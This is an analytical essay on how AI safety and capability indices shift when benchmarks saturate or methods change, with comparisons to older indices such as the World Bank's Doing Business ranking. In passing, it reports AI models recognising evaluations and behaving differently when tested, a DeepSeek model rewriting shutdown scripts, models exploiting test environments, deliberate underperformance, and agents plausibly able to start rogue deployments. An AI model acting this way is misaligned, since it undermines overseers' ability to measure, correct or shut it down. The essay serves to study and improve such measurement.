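A cumulative maximum also tends to rise as testers add models. Suppose risk scores follow a bell curve with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, and new models are no riskier than old ones. On average, the highest score among ten models will be about 45, and among 50 models about 52, a rise of roughly 16 percent, which is close to the rise Concordia found in chemical risk. The actual records may well reflect more dangerous models, since capability grew that year, but some increase would be likely even if the typical model had not changed.

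The four percentages are also hard to compare with each other. A ten-point gain raises a record of 20 by 50 percent but a record of 60 by only 17 percent. Loss of control may have had the largest percentage rise partly because it started low.

### Benchmarks that run out of room

Cyber capability grew quickly in the year before the first report. The best scores on three benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | A year earlier | 2025 report | Points left |
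|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | 68.9 | 88.0 | 12.0 |
| CyberSecEval2-VulnerabilityExploit | Exploiting flaws in software | 55.4 | 91.7 | 8.3 |
| CyBench | Hacking competitions | 25.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 |

The score on the exploitation benchmark rose 36.3 points in a year to 91.7, so it could not rise by that much again. Under the Rasch model, in which success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty, an equal gain in ability the next year would raise the score to only about 99. Progress would appear to have slowed to a fifth of its former pace, even though ability had grown by the same amount.

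Saturation also changes how much each benchmark matters, even if its weight stays the same. In an equal average of these three, CyBench accounted for about half of the remaining room for improvement at the start of the year and three quarters at the end. Later changes in that average would therefore depend mostly on its hacking-competition tasks.

Comparisons with human experts can keep scores meaningful for a while, because a reader can understand "better than an expert" without knowing how the index was built. On a test of understanding DNA and protein sequences, the best model in the 2025 report scored 71.5, against 79 for human experts. On a test of correcting laboratory protocols, four models had already beaten the experts. Once most models have passed the experts, the comparison no longer distinguishes between them, and publishers need harder tests.

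Safety tests can also become less informative over time. StrongReject, one of the tests Concordia uses, tries 31 known ways of jailbreaking a model, and in 2025 only 40 percent of models scored above 80 on it. If developers train their models to resist those 31 methods, scores will rise even if the models remain vulnerable to others, which is an example of the Goodhart effect. The large losses under adaptive attacks in Concordia AI's DeepSeek assessment show how much a fixed list of attacks might miss.

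### What a new version does to the series

Two of the biological tests in the 2025 report measure how often models refuse harmful requests. On SciKnowEval, 40 percent of models refused more than 80 percent of such requests, but only 15 percent did on SOSBench-Bio. Both tests are reasonable choices, yet replacing the first with the second would make the industry look considerably less safe even if no model had changed.

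The headline of Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026, as listed in its newsletter *AI Safety in China*, is that misuse safeguards improved while loss-of-control safety stagnated. A cumulative maximum cannot show an improvement in safeguards. Concordia AI released version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026 and announced on 12 August that "risk indices rise severalfold", with several models crossing a key threshold.

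A severalfold rise is far larger than any in the first report, where the biggest was 50 percent over a year. It could reflect much more dangerous models, since AI made great progress in cyber offence in 2026, or the new version of the platform that came with it. Under the multiplication rule, greater capability alone could raise the risk score of a model with a Capability Score of 60 by at most two thirds, because the Capability Score stops at 100. By contrast, a harder safety test that lowered a model's Safety Score from 90 to 60 would quadruple its risk score without any change in its behaviour. A new scale could have a similar effect, as could a rule that adds points when a model crosses a threshold.

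Scoring the older models with version 2.0 would separate these causes. Anyone who quotes the severalfold rise should first check that the older models' scores also come from that version, and otherwise treat July 2026 as the start of a new series.

In its DeepSeek assessment, Concordia AI tested the August 2026 model and its April predecessor with the same evaluation. It found that safety had improved substantially and that the newer model was worse at covert manipulation, because its attempts were easier to spot. Such comparisons will remain possible for models with public weights, but outsiders can no longer test closed models once developers retire them. A matched sample that spans several years will therefore contain more and more open-weight models and may be of little use for judging the leading closed ones. Publishers can partly avoid this problem by linking old and new tests statistically,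 as some capability indices do.

### Models that recognise a test

Even an unchanged benchmark can lose its meaning if models learn to recognise it. Fattahi's (2026) summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists models that distinguish safety evaluations from real use among its critical findings. When Concordia AI audited the logs from its DeepSeek assessment, it found frequent signs on two benchmarks, Agentic-Misalignment and Shutdown-Resistance, that the model recognised it was being tested. It advises caution with those results.

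A little arithmetic shows how this could produce a false trend. Let $u$ be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it takes a situation to be real, $v$ the rate when it suspects a test, and $a$ the share of test runs in which it suspects one. The benchmark then measures

$$(1-a)\,u + a\,v$$

Suppose a model misbehaves in 40 percent of the runs it treats as real and in none of those it treats as possible tests. If it treats 10 percent of runs as possible tests, its measured rate of misbehavior is 36 percent. If its successor behaves the same way but treats 60 percent of runs as possible tests, the measured rate is 16 percent. The Safety Score rises from 64 to 84, and under the multiplication rule the risk falls by more than half, although the two models are equally dangerous to their users. This is a failure of measurement invariance, because the same behavior gets a different score in a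 later model.

The error could also go the other way. A model that treats a shutdown test as fiction may act out a rebellion that it would not attempt in real use. DeepSeek's unguarded model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of cases, and that figure might therefore overstate or understate how often it would do so outside the test. Publishing each score with the share of runs in which the model showed signs of recognizing the test would at least warn readers when the two rise together, though a model can recognize a test without showing it in its output.

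Refusals and cheating can also distort Capability Scores. If a model refuses a task in a capability test, a careless scorer will record the model as unable to do it. The refusal then lowers its Capability Score, while similar refusals raise its Safety Score, so the index counts its caution twice. A model that looks up the answers gets a Capability Score that is too high. Concordia AI checked its logs for both refusals and cheating, and observed some tendency in DeepSeek's model to search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment.

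### Honesty, refusal and loss of control

Loss of control had the largest rise in the 2025 report and is the hardest of the four domains to test. Concordia relied partly on MASK, an honesty test that measures how easily someone can pressure a model into contradicting the answers it gives without pressure. Only four models scored above 80, and 30 percent scored below 50. Concordia calls honesty an important proxy and an early warning, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions.

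The argument is reasonable but limited. People who oversee an AI system rely heavily on what it reports, so lies would undermine their oversight. But a model that lies under pressure from a user is doing what someone wants, which is nearly the opposite of escaping control. A model with its own aims might be perfectly honest in MASK and lie only when the truth would get it shut down. Honesty under pressure is therefore one condition for control, and a high score on it is weak evidence that the other conditions hold.

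Refusal tests are less relevant to loss of control. They measure whether a person can get a model to help with something harmful, which is misuse. People could also cause a loss of control on purpose, so the tests are relevant when the request is, for example, that the model copy itself to another computer. But they reveal little about what a model does when nobody has asked for anything harmful. A model that refuses every dangerous request could still rewrite its own shutdown script during an ordinary programming task.

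Other evaluators look more directly at what an escape would require. AISI uses a benchmark called RepliBench to test the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as obtaining computing power on its own. AISI found that several of these skills were improving, though only in simplified environments. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR gained access to the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and studied their capabilities, their alignment and how the companies monitor them. It concluded that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Benchmarks on public models can't support that conclusion because they don't cover unreleased models or how companies monitor them.

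Concordia's work has moved in the same direction. Its assessment of DeepSeek tests whether the model can replicate itself, improve itself or act covertly over a long period, and finds limited ability in all three. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report by Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that applies a framework written with Concordia, treats uncontrolled AI research and strategic deception as separate risks. If the loss-of-control index adopted such tests, it would better measure loss-of-control risk, but the 50 percent rise of 2025 would belong to a different, narrower series. Separate scores for ability, honesty and resistance to shutdown would let readers keep following any that were still measured the same way.

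### Safety tests that measure capability

Scores on a safety benchmark can also rise simply because models are more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues used standard benchmarks to score the general capability of many models, then checked how closely results on safety benchmarks followed that score. Many followed it closely, so a developer could train a larger model and present its higher safety scores as progress in safety.

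More recent results suggest that the problem depends on the test. In Concordia's 2025 report, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. If the report's Safety Scores mostly measured capability, reasoning models would probably have scored higher. In 2026, Concordia announced that misuse safeguards were improving while loss-of-control safety was stagnating. This also suggests that the scores don't mostly measure capability, since a general rise in capability should have improved both.

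The Center for AI Safety publishes a simpler Risk Index on its AI Dashboard. The index, described in the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, averages six tests into a score from 0 to 100, with lower scores for safer models. The tests cover help with dangerous virology, resistance to jailbreaks, overconfidence, honesty under pressure, strategic deception and harmful actions in text adventure games. When the dashboard came out in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score, 33.6. Gemini 3 Pro led the capability rankings but came ninth for safety.

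One of the six tests, which compares a model's confidence on difficult academic questions with its accuracy, is still open to the criticism from 2024. A model that is always 90 percent confident and gets 20 percent of the answers right is off by 70 points. If its successor is just as confident but gets 70 percent right, it is off by only 20. The successor's Risk Index is then lower by 50/6, or more than eight points, although it has only learned more facts. A reader who follows the dashboard over several years could easily take that for a safer model. The Future of Life Institute's panel also sees these results, but it can discount one that looks misleading.

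The two indices also measure different things. The Center for AI Safety's average does not weight bad behaviour by how much harm a model could do, so a weak model that cheats and lies scores worse than a powerful one that does so slightly less. That is fine for comparing behaviour. Concordia's index is closer to what most people mean by risk, but readers need both underlying scores to know why it moved. Both indices are affected when models recognise that they are being tested. The Center for AI Safety notes that Anthropic's own audit found a tendency toward evaluation awareness and dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.5, which tops the Center's safety ranking.

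Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, reports each benchmark separately in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. The tracker's scores for misuse safeguards are easy to interpret because each is the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, that chance in November 2026 was 5.7 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be about 69 percent against the first model and 25 percent against the second. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their chances are probably higher.

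## Capability indices that link old tests to new ones

Tests of AI capability quickly become too easy. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a survey that found signs of saturation on nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. When a publisher replaces an easy test with a harder one, every model's score falls, and readers can't measure progress unless someone works out how scores on the two tests correspond. Educational examiners use item response theory to compare students who sat different exams. It estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, using all the results. The Rasch model is its simplest form.

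The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the method to AI, with models in place of students and whole benchmarks in place of questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, builds the index from 41 benchmarks and publishes one capability score per model.

### Placing models and benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI assumes that the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows a logistic curve:

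$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope sets how fast the score changes around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should rise from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

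No model has to take every test. If models A and B take one test, and B and C take another, B's two results show how the tests compare in difficulty, and so how A compares with C. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the founding paper of the index, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than one in five of the possible combinations. Epoch now leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10 and 90 percent, because a score near either end is weak evidence of how capable the model is.

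The results determine only relative positions. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores, and neither does doubling all the distances between them while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the scale by fixing the difficulty and slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande. Epoch instead fixes two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Zero on this scale is arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not 15 percent more capable than one at 130.

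### A harder test joins the scale

Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. GPT-5, at 150, scores 73 percent on it, and an invented model X, at 155, scores 82 percent. A new, harder test comes out, and the two models score 27 and 38 percent. To find the new test's difficulty and slope, turn its scores into log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which gives about −1 and −0.5:

$$\alpha(150 - D) = -1, \qquad \alpha(155 - D) = -0.5$$

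Subtracting one equation from the other gives $5\alpha = 0.5$, so the slope is 0.1 and the difficulty is 160. The calculation held the capabilities of GPT-5 and X fixed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was never run on the new test, but the equation predicts that it would score about 5 percent.

| Model | Capability | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 27% | 5% (predicted) |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 73% | 27% |
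| X | 155 | 82% | 38% |
| Y (released later) | 170 | 95% | 73% |

For Model Y, the new test is worth having because it gives a narrower capability estimate. A score between 93 and 97 percent on the old test is consistent with a capability between about 166 and 175. On the new test, the same four-point spread, from 71 to 75 percent, narrows that range to between 169 and 171.

### Why old scores still move

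Two shared models will always fit a new test exactly, because the test has two unknowns, its slope and its difficulty. A third shared model provides a check. If its capability is 145, it should score 18 percent on the new test. If it scores 30 percent instead, no single slope and difficulty fit all three results. The publisher then has to either keep the old capabilities fixed and accept that the new test fits badly, or re-estimate all the capabilities, slopes and difficulties together.

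Epoch AI warns that a model's score may shift slightly even when nobody has tested that model again, because Epoch re-estimates everything. The published scores of the two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are fixed, so a change in an anchor's raw estimate can shift other models' scores instead. In a hypothetical case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.0 on the raw scale, before conversion, GPT-5 is at 3.0, and a third model is at 4.0, which gives the third model a published score of 160. If new results lower GPT-5's raw estimate to 2.9, GPT-5 still appears at 150, and the third model rises to 161.6.

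This drift is a minor nuisance in practice, because each refit also rescores the old models with the current data and method. Readers can compare a 2024 model with a 2026 one by taking both scores from the same release of the index. The uncertainty in each score matters more than the drift. Epoch puts o1-mini at 136.6, with a 90 percent interval from 133.0 to 138.0, so a difference of two or three points between models is often no evidence that one is better.

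Scores are least certain at the top of the scale. Ho and colleagues think they somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model had done well on them yet. The estimates become more reliable only once stronger models arrive, and by then people have already quoted the early scores. Epoch also says it may revisit the two calibration points. Doing so would rebase the index, and earlier scores would need converting to be comparable with later ones.

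### A new index with each version

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, is instead a weighted average of benchmark results. The company changes the benchmarks whenever they stop being useful, and it lists nine versions of the index for 2026 alone, counting minor ones.

The top score on an index can fall while models improve. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first with a score of 63. By October, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. In between, the company dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test on which leading models had little left to gain, and added harder tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) said in September that it had "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable during major model launches, but that models were now improving too fast to wait.

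Version 5 followed on 27 October 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) described it as the biggest upgrade since January. By weight, just over a third of it consists of tests carried over without a new version:

| Tests | Weight in version 4.3 | Weight in version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Carried over (AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0, GDP.pdf) | 40% | 35% |
| Replaced by a newer edition (AA-Omniscience, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt) | 35% | 35% |
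| Removed (GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR) | 25% | – |
| New (FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science) | – | 30% |

Claude Opus 5.5, the leading model, scored 58 on version 5, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* shows the same score on version 4.3.2. But the best open-weight model's score fell from about 55 on version 4.3.2 to 46 on version 5, which widened its gap to the leader from three points to 12. A publisher who linked the versions through the leading model alone would make no adjustment and get weaker models' scores wrong.

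Two tests account for nearly seven of the 12 points. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 percent on HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37. They scored 59 and 34 percent on Terminal-Bench-Science, in which agents carry out scientific research tasks. Removing easy questions also widens gaps. The physics test CritPt v2 has 70 questions, and the index leaves out the 30 that seven leading models had solved every time. Suppose two models both solve those 30, and one solves 20 of the other 40 while the second solves ten. They score 71 and 57 percent on the full test, a gap of 14 points, but 50 and 25 percent on the 40 harder questions, a gap of 25 points.

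So open models did not fall nine points further behind in October, though the wider gap may be more accurate. For the first time, most of the index (60 percent by weight) uses private questions or answers, and developers can't train their models on questions they have never seen. If some open models owed part of their earlier scores to having seen the questions in training, version 5 corrected an error. The totals don't show how much of the wider gap comes from that correction and how much comes from harder questions.

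Artificial Analysis tested at least the leading current models under both versions, since it compares their results. In November it also regraded all models on CritPt v2 after improving how that test is marked. Regrading means marking existing answers again, so unlike running a new test, it works for models that no longer exist. It is less clear how many older models the company tested on all of version 5.

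Some changes affect scores without altering the list of tests. The August update replaced the AI models that grade the answers, which raised scores slightly. In AA-Briefcase, graders compare the office work of two models, and each model's rating comes from these comparisons. The company freezes that rating when a model joins the index, so that adding new models doesn't change it. Epoch instead lets old scores change to stay consistent with the latest evidence. But if the company brings in stricter graders for AA-Briefcase, as it may have done when it replaced the graders in September, ratings frozen before and after the change may reflect different standards.

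The versions also differ in what they measure. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) shifted the index towards tasks for AI agents, which companies choosing a model now will probably welcome. Alongside version 5, it launched a separate Progress Index that tracks capability on one continuous scale, for anyone following progress over years. The split is sensible because one number no longer has to be both current and comparable over time.

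Another way to avoid the problem is to measure gaps in time instead of points. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that leading closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and nearly twice as long, 177 days, for Amazon Ergo. Stretching part of a scale would change the gap in points but not in days, as long as the models stay in the same order. A new set of tests can still change that order.

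### Capability in minutes of human work

METR's time horizon avoids an arbitrary scale by borrowing a unit from outside AI. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give GPT-4's as 4 minutes. METR's original method fits a curve to each model $j$, where $t$ is the human time for a task and $p$ the chance of success:

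$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta_j \log_2 t$$

Half the attempts succeed when the right-hand side is zero, so the horizon is $2^{\alpha_j/\beta_j}$. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the horizon is four minutes, and the model should complete 27 percent of eight-minute tasks.

Readers can understand minutes without knowing anything about the index, which isn't true of ECI scores. But a horizon still depends on the particular collection of tasks used to measure it, which now has 228 tasks, mostly in software. If METR added tasks that take people just as long but are harder for AI, so that $\alpha$ fell from 2 to 1, the same model's horizon would halve to two minutes. The human times are also uncertain. METR typically had about four attempts per task and averaged the successful ones, but for 29 percent of tasks it had no usable attempts and used an expert's estimate instead.

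METR has revised its collection at least once. According to Meng and colleagues, the first version covered about 33 models, and version 1.1 repeated about 20 of them and extended the record to February 2026. Readers can compare the two sets of estimates on those 20 models. The remaining models have only the old figures, and a chart that mixes both versions could show a bend where the tasks changed. METR updated its chart with each major release until May 2026, when it added the last model, Claude Mythos.

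Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks and found a problem that revising the collection would not necessarily fix. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. The two statisticians estimated the relationship from the data and found that this roughly holds, except between two and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely increases. A model that can just manage two-minute tasks therefore needs only a little more ability to manage half-hour ones, and its horizon rises sharply. Going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

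Nguyen and Fithian's estimates also predict results on tasks left out of the calculation better than METR's do, which is a good reason to prefer them. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their finding matters most for claims about speed, since horizons may have risen quickly through the flat stretch without ability improving any faster than before. When Epoch launched ECI, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, going from two minutes to 30 would correspond to a gain of almost 20 points, the whole distance between the two anchor models. If Nguyen and Fithian are right, the actual gain in ability was much smaller.

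Meng and colleagues rely on an earlier study that found difficulty rising linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian's curve matches that finding over most of the range but differs from it in the flat stretch.

### Ten anchors and a price index

A small error in the spacing of a scale can matter a great deal even if the models stay in the right order, as a price index for AI services shows. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures how fast AI is getting cheaper after allowing for better models. The list prices of existing models fell only about 7 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, because companies seldom cut them. Most of the gain comes from new models that offer more capability for a similar price. Zhu therefore estimated what a fixed amount of capability would cost each month, and found a fall of about 40 percent a year.

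That calculation needs a capability scale, which Zhu built from 4,605 scores of 782 models on 64 benchmarks. Ten benchmarks serve as anchors that connect older models with newer ones. Each anchor needed at least ten scores on each side of 1 July 2024 and enough spread among the later models to tell them apart. Zhu estimated the anchors' difficulties and slopes first, then held them fixed while placing the other 54 benchmarks on the scale. This method prevents a new benchmark with few results from distorting the scale, but a fault in an anchor affects every estimate that depends on it. GPQA Diamond, which Artificial Analysis dropped as saturated, sets the scale's zero point and unit.

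Zhu then tested the anchors for drift. Two equally capable models should score equally well on a sound anchor, regardless of when they were released. Nine of the ten anchors had enough data to test, and six of those failed. The pattern is consistent with contamination, where test questions end up in the training data of later models. Self-reporting may also contribute, since developers supplied 40 percent of the scores on the anchors and 19 percent of those on other benchmarks.

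Removing the six suspect anchors barely changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders. It changed the estimated fall in prices far more. Zhu measures this fall in logarithms, and the main result is 0.51 a year. Under two of the three ways of handling measurement error, removing the anchors lowered the estimated rate by 0.40 and 0.51. Under the third, the reduction was 0.17 and might have been zero. Across all the combinations, the estimated fall in prices ranged from 29 to 59 percent a year.

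This is because a ranking doesn't show the distances between scores. Scores of 130, 150 and 160 put three models in the same order as scores of 130, 150 and 154, but the last gap is less than half as large in the second set. Multiplying or averaging capability scores, or drawing trend lines through them, relies on those distances. Epoch says that ten points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on its scale. Zhu's test of a different scale, which also draws on Epoch's collection of scores, gives a reason to treat that equality as an assumption.

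*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) uses ECI in this way to measure how far academic studies of AI trail behind the technology. The median paper tested models 10.45 points below the best one available at the time, and the gap grew by about four points a year. The conclusion that researchers test outdated models is safe because it depends only on how ECI ranks the models. The growth rate is meaningful only if a point represents the same difference in capability everywhere on the scale. It also depends on knowing when the researchers ran their tests, and among the 746 papers that stated the date, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

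### Models that break the pattern

All these methods assume that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues write that this is "of course not the case" but chose it for simplicity. Their own results show where it fails. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. An index that added several programming benchmarks in one year would therefore favour Anthropic's models over Google's, even though its formula had not changed.

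Differences between model generations threaten comparisons over time more than differences between companies do. Meng and colleagues found that models released after September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, did better than expected on hard programming problems, by about 0.40 in log-odds. Most of that excess came from the strongest reasoning models.

Epoch AI also finds a change in September 2024. Since then, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with six points a year for models that don't reason. The change in how models handle hard problems looks too small to explain the difference. An excess of 0.40 corresponds to about two ECI points on a test with ARC-AGI's slope and five on one with WeirdML's, while the faster trend adds an extra eight points every year. This comparison applies a result about competitive programming to other kinds of test, however,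 and Meng and colleagues found that the excess was still growing within their period.

Linking methods that have worked well can also fail when a new kind of model appears, which is when people most want to know how much capabilities have improved. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* examines whether saturated tests still hold useful information in the record of how a model reached its answers. An AI judge compared these records in pairs, and its verdicts predicted performance on harder questions with less than a fifth of the error of a guess based on earlier models. But judges set up with models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

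### Perplexity as a limit

An error of a few points in a scale matters more when the scale is used to limit what companies may build than when it is used in a chart. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported that they offered perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick, following a suggestion by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

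Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If $p_i$ is the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity is a single measure rather than a composite, so it doesn't require weights, a panel or a choice between kinds of average. It also takes little computation, and it keeps improving after models have reached the top marks on ordinary tests. These properties would be advantages in a limit where rival companies had to check each other's compliance.

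On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued against relying on it because perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and earns a reward for success. It can learn to use tools and finish long projects without getting any better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the limit could keep making its models more capable, and more dangerous.

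A limit would also give companies a reason to seek a poor score, whereas they normally want a good one. They could leave text like the test sample out of the training data, or divide the text into different tokens. Suppose two models give a passage the same total probability, whose natural logarithm is −160. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens, its perplexity is $e^{1.6}$, or about 5. If the other uses 80 longer tokens, its perplexity is $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. The second looks weaker, though both predict the passage equally well. Measuring per character instead of per token would remove this difference. An outside body could also keep the sample secret and replace it from time to time, but it would then have to link scores on the old sample to scores on the new one.

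A composite such as ECI would capture the gains from reinforcement learning, because it measures what models do. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic introduced its own index of this kind when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview under its scaling policy. But a company could also make its model underperform on benchmarks. And because Epoch regularly refits its index, new results for GPT-5 could move another model from just under a regulatory limit of 160 to above it. To prevent this, regulators would have to freeze one release of the index, and its benchmarks would then saturate.

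Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning is the hardest to answer, because no choice of text or unit affects it. Perplexity could still serve a more modest purpose as an early signal. If a newly trained model crossed an agreed perplexity level, the company would have to run slower, broader tests on it before training it further.

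## Three older indices outside AI

Most AI indices have existed for only two or three years, which is too short to show whether a publisher can repair an index that has lost its meaning. Three indices outside AI have longer records. The World Bank ranked countries by how easy it was to do business there until it discontinued the ranking in 2021. Transparency International rebuilt its corruption index in 2012, and the United States replaced its colour-coded terrorism alert in 2011.

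### Doing Business and Chile's rank

The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked 190 countries on how they regulated companies. It gave equal weight to ten indicators, such as starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, and averaged them. Each indicator ran from 0, for a fixed worst practice, to 100, for a fixed best one. The data came largely from lawyers, consultants and officials, who described how the rules would apply to a hypothetical firm. Governments took the ranking seriously, and Rwanda had a ministry devoted to improving its position.

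In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, apologised to Chile in the *Wall Street Journal* for changes in method that had given a wrong impression of the country. According to the Oakland Institute's copy of the article, *How World Bank Unfairly Influenced Its Own Competitiveness Rankings*, Chile's rank had worsened whenever the socialist Michelle Bachelet was president and improved under the conservative Sebastián Piñera. BusinessLIVE (2018) lists the published ranks from Bachelet's return to office: 34th in the 2014 edition, then 41st, 48th, 57th and 55th.

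A few days later, Sandefur and Wadhwa recalculated the ranks for 2006 to 2018 in *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings* (2018), using one set of indicators and one sample of countries. Most of Chile's rise and fall disappeared. Romer did a similar calculation for the last five editions in *Doing Business*, a blog post from the same month. When he used only the variables available in all five editions, Chile fell five places, compared with 21 in the published ranking. So changes of method account for roughly 16 of those places.

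The other five places may well reflect a real relative decline. Augusto Lopez-Claros, who had run the project, replied in Mother Jones' *Lopez-Claros Replies to Charges of Gaming World Bank Rankings* (2018) that Chile introduced two reforms over four editions, while Mexico introduced eight and Colombia six. But Romer warned that other fixed lists would give other ranks. The Bank made no major change of method between its 2017 and 2018 editions, and Chile rose two places on the Bank's list while falling on Romer's. Keeping the method constant removes one cause of false changes, but the ranks still depend on which method is chosen.

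### From points to places

When the Bank changed its method, it also rescored the previous year's data with the new one, a practice called back-scoring. Morck and Shou (2018) used both sets of scores in their audit, *On the Integrity of the "Ease of Doing Business" Indicators*, which the Romer affair had prompted. The table shows how many points the method changes alone added to or subtracted from Chile's scores.

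| Edition | Effect on Chile's indicators | Effect on Chile's overall score | Average effect on all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Getting credit −18.8, protecting minority investors −6.7, resolving insolvency +15.5 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| 2016 | Registering property −7.2, getting electricity −2.5, trading across borders −1.5, enforcing contracts −1.0, construction permits +2.2 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| 2017 | Paying taxes −6.5, registering property −0.8, enforcing contracts 0.0 | −0.7 | −0.3 |

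Because the overall score averages ten indicators, the 2015 figure is

$$\frac{-18.8 - 6.7 + 15.5}{10} = -1.0$$

Over the three editions, Chile lost 2.7 points and the average country lost 2.3. Morck and Shou also checked the calculations for Chile and 12 other economies against the original survey answers and found no manipulation. They conclude that nobody had targeted Chile.

That is convincing on the charge of bias, but it doesn't explain why Chile fell in the ranking. A country's rank depends on the countries just above and below it, and the average includes many that were never ranked near Chile. If Chile's closest rivals lost nothing from the new methods, they would overtake it even though countries far down the list lost as much as Chile did.

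The audit also found that published ranks differed less from constant-method ranks for Chile than for other countries, with standard deviations of 8.8 places for Chile and 14.3 for the others. Sandefur and Wadhwa had thought Chile's discrepancies were unusually large. The two findings may be compatible, because the audit's figure for other countries seems to pool them all. A country whose published rank is always 15 places too high adds to that figure even though its discrepancy stays the same over time.

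India's case shows that a small change in score can move a country several places. In October 2017 the Bank announced that India had risen from 130th to 100th. But it had already revised India's score for the previous edition from 55.27 to 56.05. In a later post for the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, Sandefur showed that the revised data would have put India 123rd in that edition. The 0.78-point correction therefore accounted for seven of the 30 places in the announced rise.

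Sandefur and Wadhwa went further in *A Change in World Bank Methodology (Not Reform) Explains India's Rise* (2018), linking the old and new series by ratio. India's credit score was 81.25 under the old method and 65 under the new one, so they multiplied its later credit scores by 1.25. India rose seven places on the linked series, or five after a reader found an error in their code.

Their title is too strong. The Bank had not substantially changed its method between the two editions, so India still rises 23 places under the Bank's own method once the data are corrected. The linking also uses a different multiplier for each country. A country that scored 65 on both credit methods keeps its 65, while India's 65 becomes 81.25, although both countries score the same under the new method. That is reasonable for tracking India's own progress but poor for ranking countries against each other. Shanta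 Devarajan, a senior director at the Bank, added on the World Bank's blog that India had carried out eight reforms in the past year.

### Improvements that added up to a problem

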